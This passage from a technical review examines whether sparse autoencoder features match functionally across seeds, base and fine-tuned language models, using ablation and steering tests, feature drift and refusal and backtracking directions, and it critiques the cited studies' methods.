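Running the later layers takes most of the output test's time. At DINOv2's layer 6, the test took about 1.08 seconds per pair, while comparing the two contributions at the edited layer took 0.01 seconds. That comparison gives the layer error introduced earlier, $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' coefficients, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The layer error is the same fraction as the output error, with the subtracted vectors in place of the output changes.

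Suppose two features have identical directions and equal strength, but their firing patterns only partly overlap, with $c = 1$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $r = 1$. The layer error is $1 + 1 - 1.2 = 0.8$, so the pair fails. A second pair has slightly different directions but identical coefficients, with $c = 0.9$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 1$. Its error is $1 + 1 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so it passes despite its lower decoder cosine.

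Changing the strength of the match cannot rescue the first pair. For fixed $c$ and $\rho$, the derivative of the error with respect to $r$ is $2r - 2c\rho$, so the error is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals

$$1 - (c\rho)^2.$$

This is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$. The first pair has $c\rho = 0.6$, so its error is at least 0.64. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7, which several of the matching studies accept as a match, has an error of at least 0.51 even if its two features fire identically. When $c\rho$ is high enough, the strength still has to be about right. At $c\rho = 0.9$, for example, a pair passes only if $r$ is between about 0.66 and 1.14.

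Li used the layer error to predict the output test, with 0.25 as the limit for both. The prediction was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. Most pairs fail at DINOv2's layer 6, so high accuracy is easier to reach there, but predicting failure for every pair would still have been wrong 304 times. Li added this rule after seeing the output test's results, but it did about as well on a second sample of features, with 32 to 38 errors per setting.

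A rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 also did well, with 57 to 86 errors. Strict geometric matching can therefore predict function when both SAEs read the same activations and feed the same later layers. The encoder cosine helps because features with similar encoder rows usually fire on the same tokens when their encoders read the same activations. This reasoning is weaker when the second encoder reads the activations of a fine-tuned model.

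Some pairs agree at the edited layer but still differ at the output. Li found eight pairs whose layer error and output error consistently fell on opposite sides of 0.25, and retested them on 250 new photographs. The disagreement clearly persisted for one pair, at DINOv2's layer 11, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The error was already 0.408 just before the encoder's final normalisation, so most of the increase came from the one remaining layer.

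Later layers can enlarge a difference between two ablations. Suppose one ablation subtracts $(1, 0)$ and the other subtracts $(1, 0.4)$, for a layer error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the later layers double the second coordinate, the ablations subtract $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.8)$ from the output, and the output error is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Later layers can also shrink a difference. On a fresh set of 500 photographs, 34 of the 42 wrong predictions at DINOv2's layer 6 were pairs that failed at the layer but passed at the output.

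### Adding a second model

The layer error predicts the output this well only because both dictionaries belong to one model. It cannot register a difference between the later layers of a base model and those of its fine-tuned version, but the output test extends easily to two models that share a vocabulary. Ablate one feature in the base model and its match in the fine-tuned model, record each model's change in logits, and compute

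$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta^{\text{ft}} - \delta^{\text{base}}\|^2}{\sum \|\delta^{\text{base}}\|^2}.$$

Suppose a feature has the same direction and a coefficient of 2 in both models, but its weight on one logit is 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. The layer error is 0. Ablating the feature lowers the logit by 2 in the base model and by 4 in the fine-tuned one, so the output error is $(4-2)^2/2^2 = 1$ and the pair fails. With the fine-tuned model first, the error is $(2-4)^2/4^2 = 0.25$ and the pair passes. An auditor should therefore compute the error in both orders.

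If the base model ignores the feature entirely, as in the earlier toy example with weights 0 and 3, the denominator is zero. Li avoids this by excluding features whose first ablation has almost no effect, which is sensible for comparing seeds. But an auditor who did the same with the base model first would miss features that gained their role during fine-tuning, which are among the most important to find.

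The auditor also needs a baseline failure rate for separately trained SAEs, which can be high. At DINOv2's layer 6, 88% of pairs failed when only the SAE's seed differed. The auditor can first train several SAEs on the base model and keep only the features that pass in all of them, as 50 to 368 of Li's 640 sampled features did. If one of these features then fails against the fine-tuned model, the seed is less likely to be the cause.

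A low layer error with a high output error would be a more specific sign that the later layers have changed. This combination is rare within one model. On the fresh photographs, only 0.6% to 2.8% of the pairs that passed at the layer failed at the output. A much higher share between two models would suggest that the later layers now use the features differently. It would not prove this, because later layers are nonlinear and could respond differently just because the rest of the activation has changed. The baseline would also have to come from the language model being studied, not from a vision encoder.

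### One latent in four language models

Ognev and colleagues used their shared dictionary to test effects across four base models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, none of which is a fine-tuned version of another. Each latent has its own direction in each model, so the features are already paired.

The researchers took 280 latents, most selected partly because their coefficients correlate well across the models. In each model, they added the latent's direction at four times its typical strong activation and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between the two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The effects are clearly related, but 0.19 is hard to interpret without knowing how high the overlap could be. Two separately trained dictionaries for the same model would be a useful comparison. The measure also misses some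 real agreement because it compares strings. For example, one latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

The models were much more alike in what the latents respond to than in what changing them does. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 of these latents separately for each model, using the text that activated them most strongly, and in 88 cases all four labels named the same concept. They also scored descriptions of a different sample of 100 latents. Scores for how well a description fits the text that activates a latent correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between models. Scores for whether changing the latent changes the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Part of that gap may be noise, since the behaviour scores were low in every model.

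They also computed Arad and colleagues' two scores, the first based on a feature's activating tokens and the second on its steering effect. The correlations between models averaged 0.52 for the first and 0.48 for the second. A feature that steers one model well therefore tends to steer another well, but it may not steer them towards the same output.

Ognev and colleagues tested that more directly with a steering experiment on 12 latents. They steered each model with its own direction for the latent while it continued 16 prompts, then used a panel of language models to judge whether the concept appeared and how coherent the text was. When the steering matched a strong natural activation, the share of texts with the concept rose by 0.16 to 0.22, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, the share rose by 0.30 to 0.42, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Steering with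 random latents at the same strength changed the share by at most 0.04.

The latents for geological layers and for text in capitals steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Latents that detect particular kinds of token, such as the names of months, steered none. This is good evidence that some latents push different models towards the same topic. That is a looser standard than Li's, since two models can both start writing about geology even when their logits change in quite different ways.

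Ognev and colleagues later added Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the four base models, without changing the dictionary. The dictionary reconstructed the new model's activations as accurately as an SAE trained for that model alone did. On six latents they examined closely, the coefficients for this model and two other added models correlated with those for the original four at 0.64 to 0.99. But the injection and steering tests included only the four base models, so the evidence for the fine-tuned model covers when latents fire but not what effects they have.

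### When ablation and steering disagree

Steering adds a feature's direction whether or not the feature would have fired, so two features can pass a steering test while firing on different inputs. Li's SAEs with permuted encoder rows are an extreme case. No pair passed the ablation test, but the two directions in each pair were identical, so steering along them with equal strength would have had identical effects.

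*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured both interventions on the same features in a toy model, where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The study trained SAEs with 128 directions on these activations and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some decoder direction was at least 0.90. For each recovered feature, it calculated each intervention's specificity, which is the ratio of its effect on that feature's output to its average effect on the others. A value near 1 means the intervention affects its target about as much as the other features.

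The better of two SAEs recovered all 22 features, with a median ablation specificity of 134 in the final run. Two of the 22 had a specificity of exactly zero, although their cosines were above 0.999. In both cases, the model had stored two features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single direction for that axis. For example, direction 78 fired whenever feature 1 was present but never when feature 8 was, so ablating it had no effect on feature 8. Steering in the negative direction, however, raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310.

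A monitor based on direction 78 would not detect feature 8 at all, even though the same direction can control it. The study therefore recommends testing a feature with the intervention that matches its intended use. By the same reasoning, a matched pair should require both tests, because steering doesn't test when the feature fires, and ablation doesn't test what the direction could do on inputs where the feature is inactive.

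The study's headline figure is less convincing. Its abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold in a poorly performing SAE were causally inert. This figure comes from the 17 of 22 matches mentioned earlier whose direction never fired, but only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90. In a retrained version of that SAE, with stricter control over randomness, 18 features passed the threshold and 3 of them were inert. The retrained SAE was also much less degraded than the original, which had recovered only about 11% of the features.

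In the final run, all five inert matches across the two SAEs involved a direction with the wrong sign, so a matching rule that kept the sign would have rejected them. The result is a strong argument against matching by absolute cosine, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does for decoder directions, but only weak evidence against matching by signed cosine.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small. It estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from 8 prompts about the concept and 8 other prompts. Only 7 concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so most of these features affected their own concept's tokens only slightly more than those of other concepts. One decoder direction was the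 closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven features are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a poorly estimated direction could cause a bad match even if the SAE has a good feature for the concept.

### Ablation results depend on the dictionary

Features that represent a single token should be the simplest to test, because the token provides an obvious output to measure. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied such features in published SAEs. For their ablations, they chose features whose decoder direction points clearly towards one token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that token. They ablated each feature wherever it fired, measured the change in that token's logit, and compared this change with the effect of ablating other features of similar strength.

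They tested seven combinations of model and SAE at nearly every layer. The SAEs came from GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a set of community SAEs that use BatchTopK. The table shows the number of layers where ablation lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did. To measure "recovery", they converted the ablated layer's activation directly into logits and calculated the share of features whose token stayed within twice its original rank.

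| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

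Ablation had a significant effect in 178 of 208 layers, but the effects were often small. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. A drop of 0.26 lowers the token's odds by about 23%. Features for ordinary nouns made up half the full sample, and only 13% of them changed the logit by more than 0.1. "Necessary" in the study's title therefore means the average effect is detectable, not that the model cannot produce the token without the feature.

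The measure also captures only part of what these features do. At the position where a feature detects a token, the output logits are for the next token, so they show whether the model is about to repeat the word but not how it uses the word it has just read. Early-layer features may mostly affect that use. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that ablations in early layers disrupted later layers much more than ablations in late layers did, but had a smaller direct effect on the token's logit.

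Cho and colleagues conclude that features from GemmaScope and BatchTopK are causally important, while LlamaScope's are redundant because others can replace them. They present this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and tested neither of the other families on those two models. The difference could therefore come from the models. Gemma uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute logits, so a direction that points towards a token's embedding also raises that token's logit. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so removing such a direction may barely change the token's rank at that layer, even if no other feature compensates. There is also little sign of redundancy in the final output, since ablation changed the token's logit by more than 0.1 for 70% of 2,872 LlamaScope features.

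The comparison between GemmaScope and BatchTopK is more reliable because both families cover the same two Gemma models. On Gemma-3-1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also paired 627 features from the two families that represent the same token in the same model. The BatchTopK features had moderately larger effects on later layers and slightly larger effects on the token's final rank.

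The rule for choosing which features fire does not seem to explain this. In a controlled comparison at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, features from an SAE that keeps a fixed number of coefficients had smaller effects than features from an SAE that keeps every coefficient above a learned threshold. The families also differ in dictionary size and training method, and the study could not determine which of these was responsible.

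Both families feed the same later layers, so the differences must come from what the ablations subtract and which tokens they subtract it from. A feature's measured importance depends on both how its SAE divides up the activation and what the model does with the concept. An auditor who used a GemmaScope SAE for the base model and a BatchTopK SAE for the fine-tuned one could find a difference in importance that fine-tuning did not cause.

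The two LlamaScope rows come closer to a proper comparison, because DeepSeek-R1-8B is a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B and the SAEs belong to the same family. The totals are similar, with significant effects in 31 and 28 of 32 layers. But Cho and colleagues did not pair individual features between the two models, so the totals could look the same even if one feature lost its effect while another gained one.

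## Features that keep their direction but fire on different inputs

Fine-tuning can change when a model uses a feature without changing the feature's direction, so the base and fine-tuned versions still match perfectly in direction. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new contexts or with new strengths, rather than creating new features. If they are right, an auditor who looks only for model-specific latents, the usual crosscoder evidence of new features, could find very few even when the model's behaviour has changed a great deal.

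### Base dictionaries on chat activations

If chat training adds few new directions, an SAE trained on the base model should still reconstruct the chat model's activations. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on three layers of each of six base models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B), using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text per SAE. They measured how much of the activations' variance the SAEs left unexplained as they changed first the text and then the model.

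Running the base model on chat conversations instead of pretraining text raised its SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same kind of text added another 2–3%, so most of the 7–8% total loss came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. New SAEs trained on the chat model did about 9% better than the transferred ones, but they had also trained on chat text. The Qwen models lost almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Transfer failed completely for the Python version of Gemma-2b.

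Earlier work explained successful transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them they computed the explained ratio,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

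where $\hat h^{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation and both squared distances are averages over tokens. The ratio is below 1 if the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so similarity between the activations cannot be the whole explanation.

The intersection ratio compares the sets of features that fire on the same token in each model, $F^{\text{base}}$ and $F^{\text{chat}}$:

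$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F^{\text{base}} \cap F^{\text{chat}}|}{|F^{\text{base}} \cup F^{\text{chat}}|}.$$

The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs use 100 features per token, so if the models share $s$ of them, the ratio is $s/(200-s)$. This range means the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of their 100 active features. Galichin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as drift, because the SAEs reconstruct the chat activations too well for a poor fit to explain it.

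Neither result is very surprising, given how they chose the tokens. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 have a squared distance of $2 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$. An SAE that misses 10% of the chat activation's squared length then has an explained ratio of 0.5, and lower cosines make the ratio smaller. The low overlap needs a baseline, since any two activations this far apart will probably have different top 100 features. Shifting the base activations by the same distance in random directions and counting how many features change would provide one. The overlap ratio also gives the weakest of the 100 features as much weight as the strongest.

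### The refusal case in Gemma 2 2B

Refusal allows a more direct test, because Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls it in chat models. This direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and adding it to a chat model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then tried to rebuild it from features in the base model's SAE. They scored each feature by how much higher its mean coefficient was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. They took the highest-scoring features from each list. For each set, they found the combination of decoder directions, with no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.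 They then steered the chat model with the result.

| | Features chosen from base activations | Features chosen from chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction, 8 features | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with the refusal direction, 64 features | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Harmless prompts refused after steering, 64 features | under 5% | about 50% |

The two lists of 64 shared only 5 features. Removing the direction built from the chat list weakened refusals of harmful requests much more than removing the one built from the base list. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training created refusal by making existing features fire on harmful instructions.

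But they ran every intervention in the chat model, so the results show which features matter for refusal there, not what the same features do in the base model. Steering the base model with the direction built from the chat list would test what they do there. If the base model also began to refuse, that would mean its later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal, and that fine-tuning mainly changed when the features fire. If it did not, fine-tuning would also have changed how later layers use the direction, as it seems to have done for Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction.

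The steering comparison was also uneven, because a least-squares fit produces a shorter vector when the fit is worse. The vector's component along the refusal direction, as a fraction of that direction's length, is the square of the cosine between them, which is $0.51^2 \approx 0.26$ for the chat list and $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$ for the base list. The intervention formula adds each vector without rescaling it, so the base list's vector pushed the activations less than half as far towards refusal. If the model starts to refuse only above a certain strength, this could explain much of the gap between 5% and 50%. Roughly doubling the length of the base list's vector would make the test fairer.

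The lists may overlap so little because the researchers read the activations at different tokens in the two models' prompts. In the chat model, they used the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. In the base model, they used a newline after the instruction. Different features could fire at these two tokens even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The overlap of 5 is still far above chance, since two random lists of 64 from 65,536 features would share 0.06 features on average.

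The lists also depend on the SAE's random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports more variation across seeds in SAEs that keep a fixed number of coefficients, like Galichin and colleagues', than in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Repeating the refusal analysis with SAEs trained from several seeds would show whether the overlap stays low.

An SAE's training text also affects how well its features capture a direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) compared two SAEs for the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one trained on web text and the other on real conversations with chatbots. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than the conversation SAE did with one. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE gains little by devoting a feature to them. Galichin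 and colleagues' SAE was also trained only on pretraining text, which may be why even 64 features reached a cosine of just 0.51.

Another result from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* supports the drift hypothesis. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The base model's activations therefore seem to already contain much of what is needed to express refusal.

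### Small changes in activations, large changes in coefficients

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also uses a frozen SAE, but starts from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B rather than the base model. The study fine-tuned four copies on different tasks and compared their activations and SAE coefficients with the original's on held-out examples. The table gives the cosines at the end of training, using the largest SAE.

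| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Coefficients, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Coefficients, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.96 is not that close to 1, since two vectors of length 1 with this cosine are 0.28 apart, more than a quarter of their length. The study nevertheless describes the activations as largely undisturbed and the change in coefficients as hidden.

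A large component common to all tokens would make the raw cosine even less informative. Suppose such a component accounts for 90% of the activations' squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it. If the remaining parts have a cosine of $c$, the overall cosine is $0.9 + 0.1c$, so an overall cosine of 0.96 means that $c$ is only 0.6, close to the coefficients' 0.557. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so its coefficients could reflect this change in the remaining parts rather than anything specific to features. Comparing the activations after subtracting their mean would be an easy check.

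The study also examines features that "flip" between active and inactive. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, adds each one to the original model's activations, and records which features switch on or off. It does not directly count flips between the original and fine-tuned models. For each direction that causes unusually many flips, it looks up the ten features that flip most often.

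One of the study's main conclusions, that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones, is therefore unreliable. It is based on 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these totals only mean that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The coefficients changed more at layer 22, as they did for the other tasks. The study also found flipped features with no obvious connection to the task, such as features for computer code after training on logical inference. These could warn of side effects, but without ablation or steering it is unclear whether they affected the output.

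### Reinforcement learning with a shared dictionary

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers in a required format. It also intervened on the model as it was before this training. The shared SAE was trained on data that included the later checkpoints, so it could learn directions that appeared only during reinforcement learning.

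At layer 27, the intersection ratio between the features active before and after training fell gradually from 1.0 to 0.716. The SAE uses 32 features per token, so if the ratio is an average over prompts, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, which suggests that a worsening fit did not cause the lower overlap. However, the SAE left more than half of the variance unexplained throughout, and a change in that part would not appear in the coefficients.

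Only about ten features changed substantially in mean coefficient. The ones that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and formatting marks, while those that grew weaker fired more on the content of the problems. The experimenters then steered the starting model with the strengthened features:

| | Starting model | Starting model, steered | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
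| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The steered results are for the best of four strengths, and accuracy fell to zero at the highest strength. Even so, this case is better evidence for drift than the refusal case, because the starting model already responded to these directions much as the trained model does, and training mainly made them fire more strongly. But the model has only 28 layers, so at most one layer follows the intervention, which left little opportunity for the readout to change. The result may not hold for features in the middle of a model.

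Ablating a small set of features linked to arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas ablating formatting features changed it by less than 1 percentage point. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a fixed high value in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The study's explanation is that the trained model keeps these features active throughout a solution, while in the starting model they fade. If so, their firing pattern over time changed, and a constant value may not reproduce that change. The starting model's later computation may also use the features less effectively, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

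### What a frozen dictionary cannot show

A frozen dictionary cannot add new directions, so it can make a new direction look like a change in when the old features fire. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a feature from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the base dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The dictionary reconstructs the rotated feature perfectly as 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second. One old feature then appears to have weakened and another to have begun firing in new contexts, when in fact a single feature changed direction.

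Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show why good reconstruction does not rule this out. They analyse a simplified, linear autoencoder whose directions are at right angles and form the columns of a matrix $W$. Its coefficients are $z = W^\top h$ and its reconstruction is $WW^\top h$. If a rotation $Q$ replaces $W$ with $WQ$, the reconstruction becomes

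$$WQQ^\top W^\top h = WW^\top h,$$

which is the same as before. The coefficients, however, change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$, so information that was in one coefficient can end up spread over many. Reconstruction therefore determines the subspace that the directions span, but not the individual directions. Real SAEs have less freedom because they must keep most coefficients at zero, so the derivation shows only that this can happen.

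Gupte and colleagues did find something similar in one experiment, in which they trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. They also trained control models on the same amount of real text. The original SAE fitted the Pythia models trained on generated text progressively worse than it fitted the controls. Further training of the SAE largely closed this gap. Classifiers that used all the features also recovered, but those that used only the few most relevant features still did worse than they did for the controls. In Gemma, the results for individual features varied between layers and measures.

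Repeated training on a model's own output does more damage than ordinary post-training, so the effects may differ in size there. Controls like these would still be useful in any study of drift, because they show how much feature overlap falls after further training of any kind. The studies of refusal, Gemma 3 and reinforcement learning all lack such a control.

Researchers have also compared refusal directions without a dictionary. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computed the direction separately in the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found a very low cosine similarity between them. Adding the base model's direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts, but the Instruct version only 8%. The Instruct version's own direction made it refuse all of them. Because the two Llama directions come from different token positions, part of the mismatch may be due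 to the prompt format. In Gemma 2 9B, where both directions come from the last token, the base direction made the chat model refuse 9% of harmless prompts, while the chat model's own direction made it refuse 75%.

Post-training does not change every direction this much. In the same study, a direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same, and the base model's version steered the fine-tuned models as effectively as their own did. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with three methods and found that each method produced a different refusal direction, all of which differed from the base model's. Later stages of post-training may change the refusal direction less. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a refusal direction taken after supervised fine-tuning still worked after all but one of the later training methods.

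These results are consistent with feature drift, because a difference between mean activations can combine many features. If harmful prompts mainly raise feature A in the base model and feature B in the chat model, the refusal direction moves from A towards B without either feature rotating. To tell drift from rotation, a researcher could train a new SAE on the chat model and look for its refusal features in the base model's SAE. Under drift, they should match base features about as closely as features match between two SAEs trained on the base model. If fine-tuning rotated or created them, the matches should be clearly worse. Both SAEs would need conversations in their training text, or the base model's SAE might lack a refusal feature only because its training text contained too few harmful requests.

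## Features that later layers use differently after fine-tuning

Ward and colleagues added the same direction to a base model and to its fine-tuned descendant to test its effect on backtracking, a switch to another line of reasoning. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far that fine-tuning can change how later layers use a feature. Galichin and colleagues did not steer the base model with the directions they tested in the chat model, so their study lacks this comparison.

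### The backtracking direction

Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a descendant that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions. They had the descendant answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labelled the sentences where it backtracked. Both models then read these same answers while the researchers recorded the activations at layer 10. For each model, they computed the direction

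$$v = \text{mean activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}.$$

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. Directions from this window steered the fine-tuned model better than directions from the backtracking sentence. Using this window also makes it less likely that the direction only encodes the word "wait", which reasoning models often use to start backtracking.

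The researchers added each direction to each model's activations while it was writing, and measured what share of its words were "wait" or "hmm".

| | Steering the base model | Steering the descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the base model | No backtracking | Backtracking |
| Direction from the descendant | No backtracking | Backtracking |

The two directions triggered backtracking about equally well in the fine-tuned model. The base model's activations therefore already contained a direction that can trigger backtracking, although it did not do so in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation.

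As baselines, they steered the descendant with random noise, its mean activation, scaled-up copies of its own activations, and directions for two other parts of reasoning (setting up a problem and making deductions). The backtracking direction had a much larger effect than any of these. But noise also made the descendant write "wait" more often, so part of the direction's effect may come from a general tendency to reconsider when something disturbs the activations.

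They also multiplied the base model's direction by the unembedding matrix and found that it does not directly promote "wait" or "but". This fits the result in the base model, because a direction that directly promoted those words would probably have worked in both models.

### Whether a cosine of 0.74 is a match

The two backtracking directions have a cosine of about 0.74. This is far above chance, since cosines between random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, and it just passes the 0.7 threshold that many matching studies use. But only $0.74^2 \approx 55\%$ of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Under Li's formula, two features with this cosine have a layer error of at least 0.45 even if they fire identically, so they would fail the ablation test, which allows at most 0.25.

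The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Both directions come from the same tokens, so anything that sets those passages apart, such as their wording, could raise the cosine even if it has little to do with backtracking. But fewer than 2% of the sentences backtrack, so sampling noise could lower it. The researchers could estimate the noise by computing the base model's direction separately on two halves of the answers. If the cosine between those two directions were only about 0.75, fine-tuning might have barely moved the direction.

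In each row of the table, both models receive the same steering vector, so its direction and length can't explain why only one of them backtracks. If each model had been steered only with its own direction, the 42-degree angle between the two directions could have explained the difference in behaviour.

### What the steering experiment leaves open

The rest of the activation still differs between the models. The base model's later layers received $h_B + s\,v$, while its descendant's received $h_D + s\,v$, where $h_B$ and $h_D$ are the two models' own activations. Backtracking may require other signals that only the descendant's early layers produce, in which case the base model's later layers might have responded to the direction if those signals had been present. Each model also generated its own text, so their inputs soon differed too. The experiment therefore shows that the same addition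 has different effects in the two models, but not that the weights of the later layers are responsible.

The keyword measure is better at confirming backtracking than at ruling it out. The researchers judged that about 83% of the sentences it flagged were backtracking, but it caught only 63–68% of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking. Both checks used text from the fine-tuned model. A base model might reconsider in words the measure would miss, such as "that can't be right".

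The direction also doesn't match backtracking exactly. It is present on many tokens where no backtracking follows, and the fine-tuned model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering with the direction had a clear effect only at moderate strengths. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. They describe their result as an existence proof because it comes from a single pair of models. They do not establish what the direction represents in the base model.

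### Steering other base models

A base model's failure to respond depends partly on how its descendant was trained. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason by steering them. They sorted reasoning steps into 5 to 15 categories and trained one vector per category in the base model, so that its next-token predictions moved towards the reasoning model's. The base model then solved maths problems while the reasoning model's activations determined when to add which vector. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

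$$\frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

Even steering vectors trained for the purpose did not help Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in Ward and colleagues' pair. On three maths tests, they closed −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% of the gap between it and the reasoning model, where a negative figure means the gap widened. Steering closed 76% of the gap on average when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% on average for four models trained by imitation, including the Llama one.

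The best comparison uses two descendants of one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering closed about 68% of the gap to the descendant trained by reinforcement learning, but only 20% for the one trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low scores could also mean their training method failed to find suitable vectors. Either way, Ward and colleagues' result should not be generalised to all reasoning models, because after reinforcement learning the change may lie more in when directions are active than in how later layers use them.

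Even when a vector works in both models, its effect can differ in size. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one per layer, without changing the model's weights. They then moved the vectors between related models. In the table, a score of 1 means the borrowed vectors improve maths accuracy as much as the model's own vectors do.

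| Model family | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |

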